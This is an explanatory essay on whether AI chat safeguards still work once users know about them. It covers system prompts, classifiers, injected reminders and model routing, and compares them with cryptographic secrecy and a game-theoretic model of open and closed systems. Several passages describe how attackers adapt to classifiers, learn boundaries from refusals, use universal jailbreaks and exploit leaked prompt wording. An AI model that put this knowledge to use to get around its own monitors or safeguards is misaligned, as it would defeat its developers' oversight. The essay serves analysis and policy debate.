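# Whether AI safety interventions must stay effective once users can see them

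## How AI safeguards work and how users come to see them

Chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to reply usefully to what people type. A model that can help a student with chemistry homework may also be able to help someone make a poison. Developers therefore add safeguards (also called safety interventions), which are measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm in use. Some safeguards are part of the model, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Others operate outside the model and inspect, alter or redirect what passes between it and the user.

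Users see little of how AI safeguards work in the chat window, but they find out a good deal about them. Companies publish some details, curious users discover others, and a blocked request shows that a safeguard is in place. So it matters whether a safeguard still works on people who know about it. A burglar alarm works almost as well when a sign on the door announces it, but drivers who know where a speed camera is can slow down for it and then speed up again. How well an AI safeguard holds up depends on exactly what people know about it and what they want.

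### The path of one message

Suppose a user pastes in the source code of a small program and asks whether an intruder could break into it. This is ordinary security work, but it is close enough to hacking that it could trigger a safeguard. The steps below combine what Anthropic and OpenAI have made public about their systems. Neither company has described this exact sequence, and both change their systems often.

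Before the user types anything, the provider places a system prompt at the start of the conversation. This prompt gives the model standing instructions about its tone, the provider's products and the requests it should decline. The chat window does not show it. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its consumer apps in August 2024 (Willison, 2024), so Claude users can look up much of the text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions for other chats.

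The user's message then goes to a classifier, a separate and usually small model that scores a message or reply and can block it, reroute it or cause some other response. One type that needs less computation, called a probe, reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it works) and looks for patterns that tend to accompany harmful content. Anthropic built the classifiers described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* by writing plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed, generating artificial training examples from those rules, and training the classifiers on the examples. A classifier fires when the score reaches a set threshold, and its firing on a particular message is called a trigger.

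Classifiers may check more than the user's own words. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude's classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. The user with the source code could therefore trigger a classifier through a comment that another programmer left in the file. Users see no sign of the classifiers unless one is triggered.

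One mild response to a trigger is an injected reminder, which is hidden text that the provider adds to the conversation to steer the model's next reply. Anthropic confirms in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published instructions for one of its models, that it may send Claude reminders "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", and that it appends at least one kind to the user's message. The user still sees only what they typed, and the only outward sign may be a change of tone in the reply.

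Many models now work through a request in a written reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the security question, the trace might describe what the program does, include a remark that the topic borders on hacking and end with a decision to help. It might also mention a reminder, if there is one. Providers show the trace in full, in summary or not at all. Developers who build on Claude can get a summary, but classifiers refuse requests to reproduce the reasoning in full, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes expecting to read the reasoning on his own machine and finding only an encrypted block. Anthropic can decrypt it. OpenAI also keeps the raw trace of its GPT-6 Astra model from outside users, according to the model's system card, the document that developers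 publish about a new model's testing and safeguards.

Classifiers also check the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic used to judge the input and the output separately. It now uses a classifier that reads the two together, because a reply can look harmless without the question it answers. Running this classifier on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so a probe that needs little compute screens everything first and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. OpenAI has a similar two-stage design for GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier determines only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" determines which category of threat the reply falls into, if any, and blocks the reply if that category is high-risk. For riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, and it can pause a reply mid-sentence while another check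 runs.

The user can notice that pause. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that a check may slow a response, and adds that a notice about a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. If the reply fails the check, the user may get a short message such as "This content can't be shown", which OpenAI listed in an earlier version of its guidance.

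A message can lead to an ordinary reply, a refusal or a reroute. In a refusal, the model may decline in its own words or a separate classifier may stop the reply, and users can't always tell which happened. In a reroute, a different and often less capable model answers. Anthropic, for example, sends some biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5. Claude users see a notice when this happens, and a label names the model that replied. They can also turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses and they decide what to do. Developers get more detail than chat users because a classifier refusal from Claude normally includes the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio".

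In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that moved emotionally sensitive ChatGPT messages to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happened message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The news site The Decoder reported that users who didn't ask received no notification.

Some safeguards cover more than a single message. OpenAI also searches for unsafe patterns across conversations, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists possible consequences for an account, from extra monitoring to a ban. A user may not learn of the monitoring until they lose access.

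### Five levels of disclosure

Users can know about a safeguard to very different degrees. A person who has only read that classifiers exist is in a weaker position than one who has a copy of the classifier. It helps to distinguish five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the user knows | In the case of the security question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That a safeguard exists | The provider runs classifiers on cybersecurity requests |
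| 2 | The rule it enforces | Checking source code for flaws is fine; writing attack code may not be |
| 3 | That it fired on this message | A notice reports that another model wrote the answer |
| 4 | How it is built, including wording and thresholds | The text of a reminder, or the score at which a classifier fires |
| 5 | The model weights themselves | A copy of the numbers that a model learned in training, which the user can run and inspect |

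People don't necessarily reach these levels in order. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would limit the model's usefulness for developing competing frontier models. The system card said these measures "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users then knew that a safeguard existed and roughly what rule it enforced, but could not tell whether it had fired on them. (Anthropic soon changed course.) People also sometimes notice that a safeguard has fired before they learn what it was for.

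Security researchers describe the same differences in terms of access. Black-box access lets a person see only a system's inputs and outputs, white-box access also reveals its internals, including the weights, and grey-box access lies in between. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute grey-box access to the safeguards of GPT-5.6, including the exact wording of its policies, live classifier labels and the safety reasoner's trace. An ordinary attacker would have had none of these. Full disclosure here means that users know everything about a safeguard except designated small secrets, comparable to passwords, that the provider can easily replace. In computer security, the phrase more often means publishing a flaw as soon as someone finds it.

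The most obvious way for users to learn about safeguards is from what companies publish. Help pages and system cards mostly reveal that a safeguard exists and what rule it enforces. Companies disclose less about how safeguards are built. OpenAI's system cards summarize an internal safeguards report but omit details that might help attackers, and its *Cybersecurity checks* mentions "defined thresholds" for suspicious activity without giving them. Occasionally a company publishes a model's weights. OpenAI lets anyone download gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content according to a written policy. OpenAI describes the safety reasoner guarding GPT-6 Astra as similar, so outsiders can study a model like the safeguard in use, though not the safeguard itself.

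Users can also learn about safeguards through leaks. A reasoning trace that mentions a reminder shows the user that a safeguard was triggered, and one that quotes the reminder reveals its wording. Prompts leak in other ways too. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) discusses leaked instructions for Claude's tools that Anthropic had left out of its published prompts. Piebald (2026) maintains a public list of the prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and updates it within minutes of each release. By June 2026 the list had more than 500 entries. A provider that relies on keeping such wording secret has to assume that it may become public within hours.

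Users can also ask the model about its safeguards. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described the tool's rules and said they came from blocks of text added for particular features. Such answers need some care, because a model can misreport its instructions or make them up, but this one is broadly consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes only one version of the prompt.

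Finally, users can infer safeguards from what the system does. In September 2025, a user writing as lex-au documented in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that some messages to GPT-5 went to a model absent from OpenAI's documentation. This is one person's case report, but Turley's statement confirmed that a router was in operation. Users can infer more when a system reveals more about each decision. Telling developers which policy area a refusal falls under helps honest ones fix problems, but it also gives dishonest ones a little information about where the boundary lies. Gathering that information in bulk from Anthropic's models costs money, because Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges only in categories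 where it measures few false alarms, presumably because honest users would otherwise pay for the classifier's mistakes.

### Attackers and ordinary users

How people use this knowledge depends on whether they want the safeguard to fail. Attackers, who do, usually rely on jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to devise a new one each time. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because serious misuse there takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and devising a new jailbreak for each exchange would soon become too much work.

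An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to defeat a particular safeguard. Disclosure could matter most here, because attackers who know more about a safeguard have more to adapt to. Researchers usually measure the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the safeguard fails. If an attacker fails nine times on a single task and succeeds on the tenth, the success rate is 10 per cent by attempts and 100 per cent by tasks. OpenAI uses both measures in the GPT-5.6 system card, for different tests, so the figures are not interchangeable.

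Most ordinary users are not trying to defeat safeguards, and some safeguards exist for their benefit. OpenAI (2025) described using its router to send conversations that show signs of acute distress to better-suited models, partly to direct people to crisis services. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to connect a seemingly harmless request with earlier signs of distress in the same conversation. In its voice product, OpenAI can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the conversation. A person who discovers such a measure might feel looked after, or might feel watched and stop confiding in the service, which could unintentionally defeat the measure's purpose.

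Other users have legitimate work that looks suspicious, like the user with the source code. They don't object to the safeguard itself, and knowing the rule helps them get their request through. OpenAI advises people whose permitted requests are blocked to try again with a narrower question that focuses on defence, but warns that rewording a forbidden request doesn't make it acceptable.

The effect of a user seeing a safeguard also depends on whom the safeguard acts on. An injected reminder acts on the model, so a user who reads it would still have to do something else to weaken it, such as arguing with the model about it. A crisis message acts on the user, so its effect depends partly on what the user thinks of it.

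### Working and being accepted

Whether a safeguard still works once people can see it is a separate question from whether they accept it. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics of the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 objected that silent interference made it hard to trust any of Anthropic's releases. Within days, Anthropic replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to a weaker model. The complaints about secrecy and trust would have applied even if the limits had stopped every request they were meant to stop.

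How well a safeguard works and how users see it affect each other over time. ChatGPT's router angered many paying subscribers, who resented losing the model they had chosen, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. OpenAI later withdrew automatic routing for users on its free and cheapest plans, citing feedback that they preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder pointed out that routing had also been expensive and that the change removed a safety feature. The router could then no longer handle sensitive messages for those users, however well it had done so before.

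## What cryptography and security engineering say about secrecy

AI companies publish some details of their safeguards and withhold others, some of which leak. People who design ciphers and computer systems have argued about this kind of secrecy since the nineteenth century. Most now think a designer should expect attackers to learn how a system works and rely on as few secrets as possible. That view began with ciphers, though, and AI safeguards differ from them in important ways.

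### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and open design

The best-known rule about secrecy comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who reviewed the ciphers of his day in *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in 1883. At the time, the French army used a code dictionary. Everyone who sent or read secret messages needed a copy, so losing one copy could expose everyone's messages. Kerckhoffs recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns.

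Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, dictionaries or machines that make up the system. The correspondents would still share a short secret key, such as a word that determines how they scramble the alphabet. The third requirement is that they must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget the part about changing the key.

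Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought he was asking too much. They argued that wartime orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, and that an army can always change its key. Kerckhoffs replied that a message from a besieged town may matter for much longer, and that a codebreaker who has solved one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. He also doubted that armies could change keys reliably during a long campaign. He wanted military schools to teach the army's cipher openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it, because officers who had learned codebreaking would make fewer careless mistakes.

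The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea a mathematical form in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which defined a cipher as a family of scrambling operations, one for each possible key. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", which covers the whole family and the probability of each key, but not the key the sender chose. He granted that real codebreakers often know less, but called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since designers must expect others to find out their system eventually. A cipher with only one possible key therefore gives no secrecy, because the enemy knows everything that the intended reader knows.

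In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computer systems in general. Their paper (excerpted for a security course in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*) lists eight design principles. One of these, open design, begins "The design should not be secret." A mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the design. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and that sceptical users can check it for themselves. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

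### Why the rule works for ciphers

Many modern ciphers use a 128-bit key, which is a string of 128 ones and zeros. Such a key is short enough to write on one line, but there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tries them one by one will need about 2^127 guesses on average, half the total. A billion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need about five billion years.

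The designer can also calculate how much a partial leak would help an attacker. If the attacker learns 20 of the 128 bits, the same computers would need about 5,000 years. If the whole key leaks, the correspondents choose a new one and keep using the same cipher. The leak exposes only messages encrypted with the old key, so other users of the cipher are unaffected.

These calculations hold only if guessing keys is the attacker's best option. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, yet Kerckhoffs showed how to solve one by hand. The most common symbol probably stands for E, and the solver can work out the rest from short words and familiar endings. Shannon estimated that 50 letters of such a message usually leave only one plausible solution. A large number of keys alone therefore doesn't make a cipher secure, and cryptographers have to look hard for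 shortcuts before they trust one.

An injected reminder is very different from a key. Suppose a provider adds the same hidden reminder whenever a certain classifier fires, and the reminder works partly because users don't know what it says. One user who discovers the text can post it online, and the secret is then lost at once for every conversation. Nobody has to guess anything, so there is no equivalent of 2^127 to calculate. The provider can write a new reminder, but the new text goes to the same users and can leak in the same way. Its wording has more in common with the French army's code dictionary than with a key. (The reminder may well keep working after the leak, because it acts on the model. In that case it never depended on secrecy.)

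In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) extends the lesson to any security system. Every secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep as few as they can and make those easy to replace.

### The case for openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, asked what AI developers could learn from the security community's long experience with these questions. One of their arguments concerns threat models, which are explicit accounts of what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions. A threat model should be just as clear about what the system does not protect. For example, an AI company might explain that a classifier is meant to stop novices from getting instructions for a weapon, but not a government laboratory with its own experts.

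When assumptions are published, it is easier to see what else is at risk if one of them fails. Researchers who broke the cryptographic scheme SIDH reported at the same time that their attack extended to SIKE, a leading candidate to replace today's encryption. Hall and colleagues found that AI researchers have made good progress in defining what their methods guarantee but have paid less attention to what those methods don't cover.

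They also argue that many people looking at a system will find more of its flaws. Companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws, and NIST, the US standards agency, chooses new cryptographic methods through competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description. But Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has noted that open code is safer only when people study it and its developers fix problems promptly. The terms of service of many AI tools forbid or discourage the testing needed to find flaws, and some developers have told researchers to redact parts of their findings. A company that published its safeguards but kept such rules would benefit much less from openness.

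Their third argument is about public trust. Most people can't judge encryption themselves, but they rely on it whenever they enter a card number online, often with no real way to opt out. Independent experts can check it for them, much as certification assures people that a bridge is safe. This argument is more about whether people accept a safeguard than whether it works. Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 might have passed an expert review, but users had no such review to rely on.

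One of the historical cases that Hall and colleagues discuss shows both the value of openness and its drawbacks. Companies and governments once released "anonymized" records, including Netflix viewing histories, believing that anonymization protected the people in them. Researchers then showed that they could identify some of those people. Later work produced differential privacy, a mathematical framework for calculating certain risks of this kind. Public attacks thus helped replace a protection that nobody had measured with one that designers could reason about precisely, but nobody could take back the records already released. The case also doesn't prove that closed systems fare worse in general, since a proof would require a formal model of attackers and defenders.

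### When secrecy helps

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder. If a company builds the best defences it can and then keeps quiet about them, attackers must first work out what they are facing. The mistake is to make secrecy the main protection, which is what critics usually mean by "security by obscurity". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, quoted in an online article also called *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, takes a similar view. He sees nothing wrong with secrecy as an extra hurdle, and gives the example of Enigma, a German cipher machine that was harder for the British to break because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its scrambling rotors.

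Shannon's framework gives a rough idea of how much security such a hurdle adds. An enemy who doesn't know which of three equally likely types of cipher the sender used can treat the type as part of the key. This triples the work at most, which is like adding 1.6 bits to a 128-bit key. A thousand equally likely designs would add only about 10 bits. An entirely new design may delay attackers for longer, but the delay ends for all of them once one person works out the design or leaks it.

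Other defences depend far more on secrecy. A bank that published the exact payment patterns it treats as suspicious would help thieves avoid them, and spammers who know what a filter detects can word their messages to avoid detection. Companies still commonly use obscurity in copy protection, although attackers have eventually broken many of these schemes. A decoy, such as a fake server that no employee has reason to use, works only while intruders can't tell it from a real one.

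Fraud rules and spam filters rely on signs that usually accompany bad behaviour, and people can change the signs without changing the behaviour. Hall and colleagues discuss this problem in AI as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They know of no good analogue in security research for a system that becomes less useful just because its details are public. Fraud rules and spam filters seem to come close, though, and an AI classifier that scores messages has more in common with them than with a cipher.

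In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when disclosure improves security and when secrecy does. He began with two slogans that can't both be true everywhere, "no security through obscurity" and the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships". He then sorted disclosures into four cases, according to whether they help attackers a little or a lot and whether they help defenders a little or a lot.

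| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: weigh both effects |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: little at stake | Military: keep secret |

Armies can often keep secrets safely because they know who their own people are and can order them to improve a defence. Disclosure does more good when many outsiders depend on a system and its designers cannot inform only the friendly ones. AI safeguards fall between these cases. The company that runs a hosted model can repair its safeguards without telling the public, as an army could, but outside researchers may find flaws that its staff have missed. Many disclosures about AI safeguards would therefore help both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends on what the company discloses.

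Swire also distinguished first attacks from repeated ones. A hidden trap may catch the first person, but others will learn to go around it. Secrecy protects firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms much less, because attackers can test them repeatedly with little effort. According to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post about a draft of the paper, Swire included a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack. He ranked such quantities only as high or low, so the model can help someone decide what to look at, but not calculate whether a particular disclosure is wise.

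The same post mentions Swire's view that secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, where people who don't know that someone is listening are less careful. Some AI safeguards work like this, such as monitoring for unsafe patterns across a user's conversations. Companies can also keep secrets to beat competitors, which Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats as a motive separate from security. A company that hides a classifier's design may be slowing down attackers or trying to stop rivals from copying it.

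### How far AI safeguards resemble ciphers

Shannon defined a cipher as perfectly secret if an enemy who intercepts an encrypted message learns nothing new about what it is likely to say. He proved that such ciphers exist, though they need at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Most everyday ciphers offer weaker secrecy, and people trust them largely because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. Evidence that AI safeguards work also comes from failed attacks, but over a much shorter period.

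AI safeguards also lack an exact definition of failure. Experts can agree on whether a codebreaker has recovered a message, but they may well disagree on whether a reply about a flaw in source code gives an intruder too much help.

A typical AI safeguard also seems to have nothing that works as a key. In Shannon's account, the intended reader of a message differs from the enemy only in knowing the key. A chat service usually can't tell its users apart this way, so its classifier has to distinguish a chemistry student from a would-be poisoner by what they write. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to specify what a system permits and refuse everything else, since mistakes then tend to show up quickly as unwanted refusals. A general-purpose chatbot can't work like that because nobody could list every harmless question. The secrets a provider does keep, such as the classifier's weights or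 the wording of a reminder, are part of the design and apply to many users at once. A provider that wanted a true key would have to design one into the safeguard.

Flaws in AI models can be difficult to repair, too. Hall and colleagues mention researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that, for this reason, biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code. A model that is vulnerable to a kind of jailbreak has no such lines to change, and further training may leave similar jailbreaks working or make the model refuse honest requests more often. This weakens the case for openness because reporting a flaw does the most good when someone can fix it.

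However, a classifier can be easier to replace than a cipher. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the classifier for all its users at once, while replacing a cipher may take years because so many devices and programs depend on it. The company loses this advantage if it releases the model's weights, since it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The most important difference may be how much an attacker learns from a failed attempt. A wrong guess at a 128-bit key rules out only one of 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, so the attacker learns almost nothing. An attacker who gets a refusal from a chatbot learns something about that message and probably about similar ones, and can then try again. Attackers can gradually learn what a classifier blocks this way, even if the company publishes nothing about it. Swire expected secrecy to do worst in this situation.

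An attacker can study a published cipher at home for years unnoticed, but every test of a hosted AI safeguard goes through the provider's servers. The provider can look for suspicious patterns, charge for refusals or close the account. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that some people, especially in the military, would keep even a sound design secret because this makes an attack harder and, in particular, more likely to be detected. The argument applies quite well to hosted AI, because hiding a safeguard's exact thresholds forces attackers to send more messages, and each message gives the provider another chance to catch them. The benefit depends on how closely the provider watches and how easily a banned user can open another account.

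### Disclosing a mechanism and disclosing a flaw

Kerckhoffs's principle is about how a system works, and following it doesn't require announcing unfixed flaws. Security researchers usually handle flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, then publishes it after a delay that allows time for a fix. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so silence can't stop an attacker from finding it independently. They also value eventual publication because it warns the people affected and helps other designers avoid the same mistake.

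In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods.

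This fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than it may seem. The companies withheld the weaknesses, not the design of any cipher, and they pointed to a remedy. NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. They acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs", so others may find the same weaknesses before everyone has switched.

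Anthropic had been much more open about an earlier discovery. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

Public scrutiny makes hidden flaws less likely, but the December weaknesses also show that it doesn't rule them out. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Some of the internet's cryptography had earned trust this way despite containing flaws from the start.

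Partial disclosure also caused problems. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three US agencies said in a joint statement on December 2 that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency described a significant threat in a separate notice that day. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Bitcoin's owners could not learn from the joint statement whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures.

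AI companies can make the same distinction with their safeguards. A company can explain what its classifiers check and how they work together without publishing a jailbreak that still gets past them. Deciding how long to keep the jailbreak secret is harder. Owners of vulnerable cryptography can move to new standards, but a company may not know how to stop a whole family of jailbreaks, so a delay meant to allow time for a fix may have no clear end. It may also be unclear whom to tell. Hall and colleagues ask whether someone who finds that a model can be made to reveal its training data should go to the developer, the owner of the data or the people the data describe.

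## A game-theoretic model of open and closed systems

The case for openness depends partly on the prediction that if outsiders can easily examine a system, well-meaning experts will find its flaws before criminals do. Security engineers have mostly defended this prediction from experience. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) used game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when their results depend on what others choose. They proved that, under certain conditions, malicious hackers are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. Some of those conditions fit ordinary software better than they fit jailbreaks.

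### How the model works

The model has two kinds of searcher. Good searchers report flaws so that someone can fix them, while bad searchers exploit or sell the flaws they find. Anyone can examine an open system without any burden, but examining a closed one takes something from the searcher, such as time or money, or exposes them to legal risk. A company can make its system more open by publishing the design, promising not to sue researchers or paying for their reports.

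Each searcher picks one system to examine, or none. If several pick the same system, the more skilled ones have a better chance of finding a flaw first. The model gives each skill level s a weight w(s), which rises with skill. When n people search the same system, searcher i finds a flaw first with probability

w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + w(s_2) + … + w(s_n))

A searcher with a weight of 3 therefore beats one with a weight of 1 three times in four, and someone who searches alone always succeeds. Good and bad searchers have the same spread of skills in the model, so skill can't explain any difference in where they go. But Park and Park assume that bad searchers usually gain more, because a serious flaw can sell for a lot of money, while people who report flaws mostly earn professional reputation, a modest bounty or the satisfaction of helping.

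Park and Park then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no searcher would do better by changing only their own choice. They count one system as more secure than another if a good searcher is more likely, and a bad searcher less likely, to find its flaw first.

### A worked example

A simplified version of the model illustrates the main idea. It has two equally skilled searchers, one good and one bad, who know everything about each other. Each chooses to examine either an open system or a closed one, and examining the closed one reduces a searcher's payoff by 0.75. Finding a flaw is worth 1 to the good searcher and 4 to the bad one. If both choose the same system, each has a 50% chance of finding the flaw first. The table gives each searcher's average payoff.

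| | Bad searcher picks open | Bad searcher picks closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Good searcher picks open** | Good 0.5, bad 2 | Good 1, bad 3.25 |
| **Good searcher picks closed** | Good 0.25, bad 4 | Good −0.25, bad 1.25 |

The good searcher does better in the open system whatever the bad searcher does. The bad searcher can predict this, so it compares sharing the open system (worth 2) with having the closed system to itself (worth 4 − 0.75 = 3.25). It therefore chooses the closed system and finds the flaw there unopposed, while the good searcher finds the flaw in the open system.

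The result depends on the cost of examining the closed system. If it were above 2, the bad searcher would rather share the open system, so nobody would examine the closed one and secrecy would work. If it were below 0.5, there would be a second equilibrium in which the good searcher examined the closed system and the bad searcher examined the open one.

This second outcome can't occur in Park and Park's own two-person model, because neither searcher knows how skilled the other is or whether the other is good or bad. Good and bad searchers of equal skill therefore expect the same competition, and the one with more to gain is more willing to bear the cost. Park and Park proved that if a find is worth at least twice the cost to a bad searcher, the first person to find the flaw is more likely to be bad in the closed system than in the open one. Below that level, the closed system may not be worth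 examining even if everyone else examines the open one.

### The main theorem

The full model allows any finite number of systems, which can differ in value and in the cost of examining them. The number of searchers is random. Each searcher's reward for a find is the system's value multiplied by the searcher's own level of motivation. A bad searcher is more likely than a good one to exceed any given level of motivation.

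The theorem has two main parts. The first applies to any equilibrium in which someone might examine a closed system. If 20 per cent of searchers are bad, they win more than 20 per cent of the value found in closed systems and less than 20 per cent of the value found in open ones. The same holds for any other percentage.

The second part compares individual systems and depends on two more conditions. There must be enough searchers on average, and bad searchers must remain clearly more common than good ones at the highest levels of motivation, after allowing for how many of each there are. Under these conditions, a good searcher is more likely to be first in any open system than in any closed one, and a bad searcher is less likely to be.

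Two forces, which Park and Park call congestion and selection, produce this result. Congestion means that each new searcher in a system reduces everyone else's chance of being first. Selection means that the cost of a closed system keeps out people who don't expect a large enough reward, and more of those people are good. As the number of searchers grows, the open systems fill up and some highly motivated people move to the closed ones. Those become crowded too, so only people with still higher motivation find them worth the cost, and bad searchers are especially common among these people.

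The number of searchers matters because a closed system is safe if nobody examines it. But if an average of five people independently target a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7 per cent. Park and Park also estimated how many searchers the theorem needs in total, assuming one open system, one closed system and 20 per cent bad searchers. When bad searchers were on average twice as motivated as good ones, an average of 6 to 28 searchers was enough, depending on the cost and on how much skill mattered. When the two groups were almost equally motivated, the least favourable case required an average of 4,303. These are cautious upper limits, and the true numbers are probably lower.

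The theorem compares systems that exist side by side, so it doesn't directly show that opening every system would reduce attacks overall. In the worked example, a company that opened the closed system might only send the bad searcher elsewhere. The benefit of openness is clearer when searchers can examine as many systems as they like, a case Park and Park also consider. With the same numbers, both searchers would examine the open system, but the good one would still avoid the closed system, because a half chance of winning 1 is worth less than the cost of 0.75. The bad searcher would find 1.5 flaws on average, compared with 1 if both systems were open.

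### How well jailbreaks fit the model

The model treats a flaw as harmless once a good searcher has found it, because someone will then fix it. This is often realistic for software. *PoCEvolve* (2026) covers 26,803 publicly catalogued flaws with a patch on GitHub. Developers had written the fix before the flaw became public in 97.1 per cent of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. The sample excludes flaws that nobody fixed, so the figure for all software is probably lower.

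AI companies are less ready to receive such reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws. Policies accepted reports of jailbreaks in only 27 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Some companies, including Anthropic, do pay for reports of jailbreaks, but paying for them doesn't make jailbreaks easier to fix.

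If nobody fixes the flaws that good searchers report, it hardly matters who finds them first, and openness mainly saves attackers the effort of examining the system. Yet the theorem might hold more strongly in this case. Park and Park suggest that people will gain less from reporting flaws that nobody is likely to fix, which would widen the gap in motivation between good and bad searchers. Closed systems would then attract an even worse mix of searchers, but the better mix at open systems would not make those systems any safer.

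Software may be moving in the same direction. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) posted the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who argues that AI models can now find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. She calls for repairing them much faster, partly by investing in automated tools.

The model also assumes that the first finder shuts out everyone else. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), which models how bug bounties affect the race between ethical and malicious hackers, similarly gives the second finder no reward. In practice, several people can use the same flaw, and a good searcher who finds it second can still help end an attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 software flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. The attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the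 volume of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold, so the announcements that let defenders respond also brought in many more attackers.

Fixing a flaw can reveal it to others. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, the blogger jefftk describes a case in which someone quietly fixed a serious bug in public code, hoping that outsiders would not notice for a few days, but somebody noticed and announced it. This risk is lower for hosted classifiers because a company can repair them privately.

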